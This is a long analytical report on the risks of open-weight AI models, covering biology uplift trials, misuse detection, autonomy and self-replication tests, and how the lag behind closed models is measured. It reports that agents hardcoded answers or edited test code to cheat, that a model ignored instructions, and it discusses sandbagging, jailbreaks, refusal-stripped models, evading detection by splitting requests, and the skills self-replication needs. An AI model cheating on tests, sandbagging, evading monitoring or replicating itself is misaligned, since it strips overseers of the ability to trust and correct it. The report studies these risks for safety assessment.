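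A new laboratory trial would be better evidence, but trials take a long time. METR (2026) puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million spent on the biology benchmark LAB-Bench. The larger obstacle was the work, which took four people over a year. Hindustan Times reports that four new frontier models with better biological abilities appeared in the six months it took Active Site to publish its results. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up later in 2026, but it does not seem to be public yet. There may be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

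The newer tests that OpenAI described in November 2026 come closer to laboratory work but do not measure uplift. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes another test, which measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can do on its own. Neither test shows whether a novice could use the model's help.

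The delay matters more for open-weight models because a developer can't withdraw them if a trial later finds large uplift. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, while Active Site's participants needed eight weeks in the laboratory alone. A developer that wanted this kind of evidence before release would have to wait months or rely on a trial of an earlier model.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The upper end of Active Site's interval for uplift from the mid-2025 models was only about 2.6 times.

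Trials with novices also leave out people who already have the skills. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic found that PhD-level biologists using its Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better protocols than those with only the internet. Every protocol still had errors that would have made it fail. An expert may be able to find and fix such errors, so a model could be more dangerous when used by an expert than trials with novices suggest.

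### Misuse that Anthropic could see

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could potentially aid the development of biological weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), a physician's commentary, similarly describes research that could have supported a weapon. This is a weaker claim than saying someone was building one, because the same research can have legitimate uses.

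Anthropic could find these cases because it hosts Claude, so it can connect suspicious sessions and see how a project develops. Connecting sessions matters because people who want to avoid detection often divide up their work. In one case in the same report, a group in northern Yemen developing guided weapons split its requests across many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. Anthropic still identified the group and banned its accounts.

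Companies that host models can also study misuse on a larger scale. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to show the attackers' techniques. It found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations.

The record is incomplete even for Claude. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and it says it chose the September cases because they were notable rather than typical. Nobody can monitor everyone who runs Kimi K3, so comparing its number of reported cases with Claude's is a poor way to judge which model people misuse more.

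### Misuse of models that run locally

When someone misuses an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no log to search. Investigators might learn about the misuse if they seize the computer, find the model's files in malware or hear about it from someone involved. Companies that host open-weight models for users could keep records, but a person worried about being caught has good reason to avoid them.

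Anthropic notes that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have historically uncovered weapons programmes by piecing together evidence from recovered hardware and public sources. They would still have to do this if a programme got help from a locally run model, probably long after it had received that help.

Anthropic's report does give a few glimpses of activity beyond its control:

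- A researcher in China linked to the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences used Claude to build software for targeting air defences. The researcher also connected the software to a self-hosted model on an internal network.
- A group of freelancers in Russia designed a swarm of attack drones in which a small language model on board would choose between attacking, observing and returning. They tested the system in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards.
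- The Yemen group had already built an offline simulation toolkit that did not depend on Claude, so losing access would not necessarily stop its work.

Anthropic does not say whether the two models were open-weight. They may well have been, since anyone can run such a model privately, but the users could also have trained their own. The Yemen toolkit was engineering software and may not have contained a language model.

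These cases show that people developing weapons already want AI tools that keep working without an outside company. They don't show how much the local models helped, or that an open-weight model gave anyone a dangerous ability they would otherwise have lacked. All three concern conventional weapons, so they are poor evidence about biology. Anthropic learned of the local tools while investigating the same people's use of Claude, so someone who used only local models would not have appeared in its records.

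Models that don't refuse requests are easy to find. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counts more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", meaning edited to stop refusing. This count shows how many such models are available, not how often people misuse them. It probably includes many versions of the same models, and people have harmless reasons to want one that doesn't refuse. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because safeguards on closed models had blocked the work.

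CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard jailbroke Kimi K2.6 and obtained instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard was testing the model, so this is evidence of what a user could get it to produce, not of criminal use. It is unclear whether the instructions would have worked.

No biological attack is known to have used an open-weight model, but this is only weak evidence that the models are safe, because biological attacks are rare anyway. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the country's deadliest modern bioweapon attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. If serious attacks happened at random about once every ten years, and open-weight models doubled that rate, the chance of seeing no attack in two years would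 fall only from 82% to 67%.

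## Tests of autonomy and loss of control

Autonomy thresholds concern what a model could do with little or no human direction, whereas thresholds for biology and cyber attack mostly concern people who use a model to do harm. They cover a model working unaided on long tasks, copying itself to other computers (self-replication), automating AI research and acting against instructions. Together these could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. Not all of these have formal thresholds. OpenAI, for instance, has none for self-replication.

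### Ability and tendency

Tests can measure a model's ability to replicate, such as by copying its weights to a rented server when a tester asks it to, or its tendency to do so unasked or after someone has told it not to. Most published tests measure ability, because a tester can set a task and check the result. Tendencies are harder to measure because a rare behaviour may take thousands of runs to appear.

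If a model deliberately did badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, it would look less capable than it is. METR acknowledges that its tests of open-weight models would not reliably catch this.

A weak tendency is less reassuring in an open-weight model than in a closed one, because a user can supply the goal. Someone who downloads the weights can tell the model to spread, and fine-tune it if it refuses. Tendencies still matter for accidents, in which an ordinary user's agent does something nobody asked for. However, test results for tendencies apply only to the version tested.

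### METR's time horizons

A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR times experts on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the experts' times.

In June 2025, METR published horizons for six DeepSeek and Qwen models. It ran each model eight times on 131 tasks and also used a set of very short ones. The table pairs each model with the closed model whose horizon was nearest and gives the lag between their release dates.

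| Open-weight model | 50% horizon in minutes (interval) | Nearest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B (June 2024) | 2.2 (0.7–4.7) | Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 15–27 months |
| Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) | 5.2 (2.2–10.8) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 18 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 18.5 (8.8–34.7) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 6 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 26.9 (13.7–50.6) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version (October 2024) | 3 months |
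| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (March 2025) | 23.1 (11.0–41.8) | o1-preview (September 2024) | 6 months |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (May 2025) | 31.2 (13.0–63.9) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version (October 2024) | 7 months |

The six models did not include Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so the long lags for Qwen may not describe the best open-weight model of 2024. The intervals are also very wide, and R1-0528's includes the estimates for closed models released three to eleven months earlier. Their width probably overstates the doubt about which model was ahead, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and the models were tested on largely the same ones.

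R1's results show how much the estimated lag depends on the method. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), published in March and based on a different set of tasks, gives R1 a horizon of 35 minutes, slightly better than o1-preview and much worse than the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1 came out about four months after o1-preview, yet METR put the lag of open-weight models at seven months. METR may have considered R1's weaker results on AI research, where R1 was closer to GPT-4o, which was eight months old when R1 came out.

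Open-weight models were further behind on reliability. R1-0528 had an 80% horizon of under four minutes, placing it between closed models released eight and eleven months earlier. The 80% horizon may be more relevant to unaided work than the 50% horizon, since an agent that fails half its tasks needs somebody to notice and restart it.

METR added gpt-oss-120b to its running record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in August 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking that November. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* gives Kimi's time horizons as 58 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. These second-hand figures put it level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about eight months older.

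Repeated attempts may not make up the difference on long tasks. The LessWrong user louismegatron initially argued that Chinese models could usually match the leading American ones on METR's tasks if users ran them twice, treating each attempt as an independent chance. After another user questioned the assumption of independence, louismegatron checked the results task by task and withdrew much of the claim. Beyond a certain task length, Kimi K2 Thinking almost always failed, while the best closed models sometimes succeeded. GLM-5.2 had a similar problem on long cyber attacks.

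### Limits of the time-horizon evidence

METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. The open-weight results are all far below this 16-hour limit, but it could affect later estimates of the lag. Once several closed models are above 16 hours, METR can't tell which of them a new open-weight model has matched.

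The measurements also stop in 2025, which is a more immediate problem. According to louismegatron, METR's revised set of tasks had no results for Chinese models, and METR added only closed models in the updates it listed from December 2025 to May 2026. METR does not appear to have published time horizons for GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

Part of the reason is that METR has limited staff and, to protect its private tasks, needs a host that runs an open-weight model correctly and keeps no data. *How far behind are open models* points out that such hosts sometimes have faults that subtly weaken a model, which would make the lag look longer than it is.

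METR also spent only about one working day adapting its tools to each of the six models, less than for some earlier ones. It had found that R1 was sensitive to such adaptation. R1 sometimes invented the output of a command it had not run, and it had trouble recovering from its own mistakes. METR thought basic training for agent work might improve R1 significantly. Anyone with the weights and enough money could try this, so the horizon METR measured may not be R1's limit.

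### Automated AI research

METR also tested R1 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that require experiments and careful use of computing power. With 16 hours per problem, R1 did about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile. It needed those 16 hours to match what o1 achieved in one hour. METR concluded that R1 probably could not speed up progress in AI algorithms by much.

METR split the 16 hours into 32 separate 30-minute runs of R1 and kept the best result. The score therefore shows what R1 can achieve in many short attempts, but it is little evidence of whether R1 could persist through setbacks on a research project for two working days.

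OpenAI judged gpt-oss too far from the High threshold for AI research to need testing with malicious fine-tuning. That was probably reasonable in August 2025, but applying the same reasoning to the open-weight models of late 2026 would require new tests.

### Component skills of self-replication

UK AISI developed *RepliBench* to test the skills a model would need to spread without help. It has 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining money and other resources, copying model weights out of a secured system, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running. UK AISI runs the tests in a closed environment and, where it can, simulates services such as cloud providers and payment processors.

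AISI tested five frontier models and found that none posed a credible threat of self-replication. The models could rent cloud servers, write programs that spread themselves and copy weights past simple security. But they had trouble with identity checks at financial and cloud companies, and with setting up copies that would keep running.

UK AISI tests the parts of replication separately, not as one continuous task. If a model can't do a necessary part, that is good evidence that it can't replicate. Passing every part would be much weaker evidence that it can, because an agent in the real world would have to do them in sequence while people tried to stop it.

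Keeping copies running is probably the most essential part of self-replication. If each copy starts an average of 0.8 new ones before somebody shuts it down, a hundred copies lead to 80, then 64, and eventually none. If the average is 1.2, the hundred become 120, then 144, and the number keeps growing. A model that is good at making copies could therefore end up with none if it is bad at protecting them.

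UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks three kinds of autonomy task: basic precursor skills, simplified self-replication and simplified AI research. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute judged models unlikely to replicate under real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. The institute had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

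AISI does not name the models behind these trends, so its results can't be tied to any particular open-weight model. *SOCK* (2025), a smaller benchmark, tests both open-weight and closed models on five tasks that use ordinary command-line tools in a controlled environment, so it measures technical skill more than the ability to keep running on other people's computers.

Publishing the weights also removes one of the obstacles that AISI tests for, because an agent built on an open-weight model can download its own weights instead of stealing them. A human accomplice could help the agent pass the identity checks. The remaining obstacles depend partly on the model's size. A copy of gpt-oss-120b needs one high-end chip, while the largest open-weight models need far more hardware, which is expensive and easier for a cloud company to notice.

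### Acting against instructions

The clearest figures on disobedience in open-weight models are a by-product of METR's work on time horizons. METR used another AI model to search the 1,048 runs from each tested model for attempts to cheat, then inspected the most suspicious runs by hand.

| Model | Cheating attempts found |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 6 |
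| Qwen2-72B | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 |

Most often, the agent wrote the expected answers directly into its program or edited the test code, although the instructions forbade this. None of the attempts earned a full score. The true number of attempts could be higher, because METR told the monitoring model to give a lower rating when unsure and checked only runs rated at least 8 out of 10.

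R1-0528 cheated more than seven times as often as the original R1. The difference is probably real, although several attempts may have come from the same task, which would weaken the evidence. METR published no matching counts for closed models alongside these results, so the results can't show whether open-weight models disobey more than closed ones.

Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. In both findings, models broke rules to finish a task. It would be much more worrying if a model pursued a goal of its own or resisted shutdown, but neither finding shows this.

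The Next Web reported that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 did not refuse dangerous tasks. This is strong evidence about misuse but almost no evidence about loss of control, because a model that attempts every dangerous task is doing what its user asked.

### Comparison with the autonomy thresholds

No developer or government institute appears to have reported that an open-weight model reached an autonomy threshold. For 2025 models, this is fairly convincing evidence that none did. METR designed its tasks to be easier than real autonomous crime, replication or AI research, so R1's failure on most of the longer tasks is good evidence that it lacked those abilities.

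In November 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a closed model, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR considered the model a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, which it had already judged unlikely to lead to dangerous automation of AI research or to "rogue replication". Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model released the same month, had a reported horizon of about one hour. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR's judgement also concerned a model on OpenAI's own servers, so it does not fully apply to a model with published weights. Still, Kimi's much shorter horizon makes it unlikely that it had crossed a threshold.

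The evidence for 2026 is much thinner. CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released a month after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If GLM-5.2's autonomy matched its general ability, its time horizon would be several hours. It may well be shorter, because AISI and Irregular both found that GLM-5.2 did worse on long attacks than on short tasks. GLM-5.3 did better on long attacks, so an estimate for GLM-5.2 might already be too low for the best open-weight model. METR would probably need at least one or two weeks for a direct test, based on its account of how long an evaluation usually takes.

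### Why release matters differently here

An agent built on a closed model depends on the developer's servers for every step. It could copy its program to another computer, but the copy would stop working once the developer cut off access. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra while it tightened security. Z.ai cannot pause the use of GLM-5.3 copies that other people have downloaded.

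Somebody would have to find each copy and get the computer's owner to turn it off. Cloud companies could do much of this for copies on rented servers, but they could do little about private hardware, particularly if its owner wanted the agent to keep running.

Methods for assessing loss of control also assume that a developer controls the model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers what a company's past incidents reveal, whether its internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up its research. A company that publishes weights can answer these questions about its own use of the model, but it can't judge whether agents run by other users could do serious harm without being caught, because that depends on monitoring those users may not have. Incidents are also spread among thousands of users, who have no duty to report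 them.

Open weights make some of the research easier. METR lists its three evaluation reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement, so it did not need a developer's permission to test the models or publish the results. Outsiders can also examine a model's weights to study why it cheats. But if they find a dangerous tendency after release, the developer can correct it only in the next version.

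## How the lag between open and closed models is measured

AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind closed models in cyber security, while METR estimated lags of three months to more than a year for earlier DeepSeek and Qwen models. The estimates differ partly because lags vary between models and between skills, and partly because each group measures them differently.

### Months and points

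For a given level of capability c, the lag is

L(c) = T_open(c) − T_closed(c)

where T_open(c) is the date an open-weight model first reached that level and T_closed(c) is the date a closed one did. Each level has its own lag. If no open-weight model has reached a level, nobody knows its lag yet, only that it is at least as long as the wait so far.

People also quote the gap in score, which is the best closed model's score minus the best open-weight model's score on the same day. The gap and the lag can move in opposite directions. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in January 2025, 58 in January 2026 and 74 in July 2026, and open-weight models reach the first two of those scores in January and July 2026:

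| Date | Best closed score | Best open score | Gap | Lag at the open model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 58 | 50 | 8 points | 12 months |
| July 2026 | 74 | 58 | 16 points | 6 months |

The lag halved because open-weight developers caught up with January's closed model quickly. The gap still doubled, because a closed developer had meanwhile made an unusually large jump. Neither figure predicts how long the open-weight developers will take to reach 74.

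*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag by finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as each open-weight model on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

### Putting many tests on one scale

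To say that two models are at the same level, someone has to combine their results on many tests, and the models may not have taken the same ones. CAISI does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. When students sit an exam, their answers give information about both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats AI models as the students. It assumes that a model with capability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability

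p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results. It used 35 models and 15 benchmarks for its overall scale, and fitted a separate scale for cyber.

On CAISI's charts, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. (Chess ratings use the same spacing.) Suppose a closed model solves a task 80% of the time, which is odds of 4, and an open-weight model is 200 points below it. The open-weight model's odds are lower by a factor of 10^(200/400) ≈ 3.16, which makes them 1.26. Its chance of success is therefore

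1.26 / (1 + 1.26) ≈ 56%.

If the closed model solves a harder task 20% of the time, the same 200-point gap means the open-weight model would solve it about 7% of the time.

This method assumes that a model's advantage in odds is the same on every task. GLM-5.2 doesn't fit that assumption well, because it kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks and fell behind on long attacks, so its overall score depends on the mix of tasks. CAISI's cyber scale uses hacking challenges and tests of exploiting known flaws, but no simulated networks, so it probably understates GLM-5.2's lag on sustained attacks.

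A score based on few tasks is also uncertain. UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 on this scale using results from only one benchmark, which had 41 tasks. They gave it a wider interval than the other models and did not state a lag in months.

### Epoch's two estimates

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is another score that combines many benchmarks. It also relies on item response theory, according to the forum post *How far do open weights trail the frontier*. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index.

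In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged behind closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The lag for that day was the time between the two dates.

This lag grows by a day every day between open-weight releases, and Epoch's average includes the lag on those days. Comparing release dates, as UK AISI and CAISI did for GLM-5.2, instead gives the lag on the day the open-weight model came out, when it is shortest.

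To test whether one model was "significantly better" than another, Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark results and recalculated every model's score. If the open-weight model beat an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counted it as having caught up. This test favors open-weight models. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

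Even for one model, the measured lag can depend on the score at which it is measured. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch scored it at 151.6. It appears to have been the first open-weight model in Epoch's data to pass GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old, so the lag at a score of 150 was about eight months. At Kimi K2.6's own score, the lag may have been only five months, because Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, came out in November 2025. Closed models improve in steps, so an open-weight model that slightly beats an old leader can have a much shorter lag than one that only equals it.

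In an earlier estimate, from October 2025, Epoch AI measured the lag at each score that both open and closed models had reached since January 2023, and averaged over the scores instead of the days. The result was 3.5 months, which Epoch rounded down to three in its headline. This method leaves out scores that open-weight models haven't reached, so a big jump by a closed developer doesn't affect the average until an open-weight model matches it.

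Individual lags also vary widely around the average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, and Epoch counted it as level although it scored a point lower. But Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

The two estimates do not establish that the lag grew from three months to four. Epoch's 90% interval for the October figure runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the two studies used different methods. The index also changed between the studies. GPT-5 led DeepSeek-R1-0528 by 10.4 points in October, but by only 7.8 points in Epoch's revised scores as of May.

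### Why the published lags differ

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives only an upper limit of one year for the lag between open and closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research on the subject, gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
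|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2, level with GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2, level with Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
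| CAISI, September 2026 (reported by The Straits Times) | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | Leading models | About 7 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | General | Leading models | Less than 12 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they measure different abilities. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber than overall, which would make sense if Z.ai had concentrated on coding and related skills. But both figures depend on matching GLM-5.2 to the closed model it most resembled, and the estimates have error bars, so a slightly different score could have matched it to a model released a month or two earlier or later.

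The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. yaroslavvb and CAISI both estimated GLM-5.2's general ability, but one matched it to a model from March 2026 and the other to a model from December 2025. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* reports that replacing Artificial Analysis's index with Epoch's in a chart of the lag produced a noticeably different curve. With Artificial Analysis's index, the lag had seemed to collapse at the end of the chart.

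*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to use one fixed set of benchmarks for every period, because each benchmark is only useful for comparing models from a particular time. Old models score near zero on today's hardest tests, and new ones score near 100% on the old tests, so the scores hide real differences between models. CAISI's mathematics results have this problem. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on questions from the Stanford Math Tournament, above Claude Mythos Preview's 95.0%, but that is very little evidence that GLM-5.2 was better at mathematics. Item response theory helps by accounting for each task's difficulty, but it still needs some tasks hard enough to separate the best models.

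CAISI's and Barry's estimates for GLM-5.3 may be closer than they look. If Barry's lag of six to seven months is counted from 28 August, when Z.ai published the weights, the model equalled the closed frontier of around February. If he 
counted back from 16 October, when Epoch published his estimate, the model would match the frontier of mid-March to mid-April, which is not far from CAISI's estimate.

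CAISI's charts also compare the best American models with the best Chinese ones, whether or not the developers published the weights, while Epoch compares open-weight models with the overall frontier. This difference doesn't matter for GLM-5.2, because CAISI considered it probably the best open-weight model from any country when it came out. It would matter if the best Chinese model were closed or the best open-weight model were American.

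### Refusals and effort

CAISI turned off the closed models' system-level safeguards for its capability tests but left refusal training in place in both open and closed models, so the comparison was fairly even on this point.

A malicious user can remove GLM-5.2's refusals by modifying its weights, but can't turn off Claude's classifiers. Testing an open-weight model with its refusals intact can therefore underestimate what such a user could do with it and overestimate the lag. This effect is probably small in cyber, because GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit-building tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. It could be large in biology, where refusals had hidden much of gpt-oss's knowledge.

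Because the closed models are tested with their classifiers turned off, the lag is measured against abilities that ordinary customers can't fully use. This is the right comparison for estimating how fast a capability spreads.

Testers may also put less effort into getting the best performance from open-weight models, as UK AISI acknowledged about its own tests. Small choices can affect scores. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. A tester who didn't know about the prompt would have found a longer lag. To rule out faults in its own hosting, CAISI checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published results.

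### Training towards the tests

Public benchmarks can bias the lag in the other direction. A developer that knows which tests people will use can train its model to score higher on them without improving the model's general ability as much. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may do this more aggressively than closed ones, since open models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models* compares separate sets of public and private benchmarks and estimates, from data it acknowledges are imperfect, that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If the same factor applied to Epoch's four-month estimate, the lag would be nearer eight months, but Epoch also runs some private tests, so the correction should probably be smaller.

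CAISI's PortBench is one of the private tests. A model gets a working command-line program and has to rewrite it in another programming language, and CAISI checks the new version against hidden test cases. In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public test, models have to fix real problems in open-source software.

| Software test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
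|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (unpublished) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 was six percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 behind on the private one. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench, so the lag on this kind of work was more than four months. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as roughly between that of the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

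But the evidence is less consistent than the percentages suggest, because a high score leaves less room for a gap. On a rough conversion to CAISI's scale, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 60 points on SWE-bench Verified and 280 on PortBench, a huge difference. It trailed Opus 4.8 by about 135 points on both. So the private test made GLM-5.2 look much worse compared with GPT-5.5, and no worse compared with Opus 4.8. (The conversion treats all the tasks in a test as equally hard, so it could easily be some way off.)

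Claude models may also do unusually well on SWE-bench Verified, or GPT-5.5 may be unusually good at translating programs. PortBench is a good reason to suspect that public tests understate the lag, but one benchmark isn't enough to tell by how much.

### When to start and stop the clock

Most estimates measure the lag from a closed model's release date. Its developer may have been using it for weeks or months by then, in which case the full lag is longer. Almost four weeks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI announced that the model might have Critical cyber ability. Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and companies sometimes keep their strongest models private, which also makes the measured lag too short.

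A limited release, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, makes the starting date harder to choose. Counting from April is reasonable for a study of how quickly other developers matched Anthropic. A study of how long the public could get a capability only through closed services would have to count from the first comparable model that ordinary customers could use, which would shorten the lag.

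The lag should be measured to the day the open model's weights became public, because until then the developer can still restrict access. GLM-5.3's weights became public two weeks after the model was announced, so measuring to the announcement would make the estimate two weeks too short, a noticeable error in a lag of four months.

Missing results for open-weight models can also bias the measured lag. When Epoch published its October 2025 estimate, it had too few results to score gpt-oss-120b and some other recent open-weight models, so it warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was.

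### Running the models at home

After a capability reaches an open-weight model, it can take longer to reach one that runs on an ordinary computer. The main obstacle is memory. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, as in the compressed version of GLM-5.2 that CAISI tested, the weights alone would need about 1,000 gigabytes, while a top gaming card has around 32. Even at half a byte each, such a card could hold at most 64 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because the model also needs working memory. People with only a gaming card therefore have to wait for a much smaller model with the same ability.

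In August 2025, Epoch estimated that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year. That year is counted from the frontier model's release, so it includes the time open-weight models of any size take to catch up. If that takes about four months, a capability would reach consumer hardware up to about eight months later.

This estimate is only a rough guide for the models of late 2026, because it is more than a year old and concerns general performance. Small models can store fewer facts, so the delay may be longer for biology, which relies heavily on detailed knowledge, than for tasks that depend mostly on reasoning.

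The delay also matters less to anyone who can rent a larger machine. Waiting for a smaller model makes the most sense for someone who can't afford to rent, or who doesn't want a hosting company to have a record of what they do.

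## When open-weight models match systems given heightened biological safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, and on 17 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having High capability in biology. If open-weight models trail closed ones by a fairly steady lag, adding that lag to these dates gives a rough estimate of when anyone could download a model with similar biological ability. Test results can then show whether the estimate is wrong.

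### Adding a lag to a release date

The projection has four steps:

1. Pick a closed model and note why its developer added safeguards.
2. Take the date the model came out.
3. Add a range of lags.
4. Compare the resulting dates with tests of open-weight models.

In symbols,

T_open = T_closed + L

where L is the lag. A range of 4 to 10 months covers UK AISI's estimates for cyber and most recent estimates for general ability. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* also puts the lead of closed models at around four months. The table adds a slow case of 14 months, about the time DeepSeek-V2 took to catch up with GPT-4.

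| Closed model | Release | 4 months | 7 months | 10 months | 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Late September 2025 | Late December 2025 | Late March 2026 | Late July 2026 |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Mid-November 2025 | Mid-February 2026 | Mid-May 2026 | Mid-September 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Early December 2025 | Early March 2026 | Early June 2026 | Early October 2026 |

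The third step is the weakest because nobody seems to have published a measured lag for biology, so the projection uses one from hacking tests and general benchmarks. The range is not a confidence interval, and a biological lag of two months or eighteen months would not be very surprising.

An error of a few months in the estimated lag matters because closed models have improved so fast. Anthropic reports that Claude went from scoring below world-class experts on virology troubleshooting to comfortably above them within a year. Getting the lag wrong by six months could therefore mean misjudging whether an open-weight model is better or worse than a specialist on such questions.

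Anthropic described its ASL-3 decision as "a precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). The window from September 2025 to March 2026 is therefore an estimate of when an open-weight model reached the level at which Anthropic became unsure.

### Has an open-weight model matched the first safeguarded systems?

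Open-weight models have almost certainly matched the general ability of some systems given heightened biological safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released five months after ChatGPT agent. Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 on Epoch's index on 20 April 2026, within the 4-to-10-month window for that model.

A different measure gives a very different date. Özcan and colleagues pointed out in July 2025 that DeepSeek's updated R1 was already ahead of Claude Opus 4 on an aggregate of capability benchmarks. DeepSeek released that version in the same month Anthropic released Opus 4, so the lag on this measure was close to zero. They acknowledged that the benchmarks did not match Anthropic's risk tests. CAISI's later results suggest this caution was right, at least in cyber, where Opus 4 did much better than the updated R1.

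General benchmarks can also overstate a new model's abilities. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, thought Kimi K3's brittleness suggested "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to popular tests at the expense of its performance on other tasks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in the comparison, but the institutes' cyber results for Kimi K3 give his suspicion some support.

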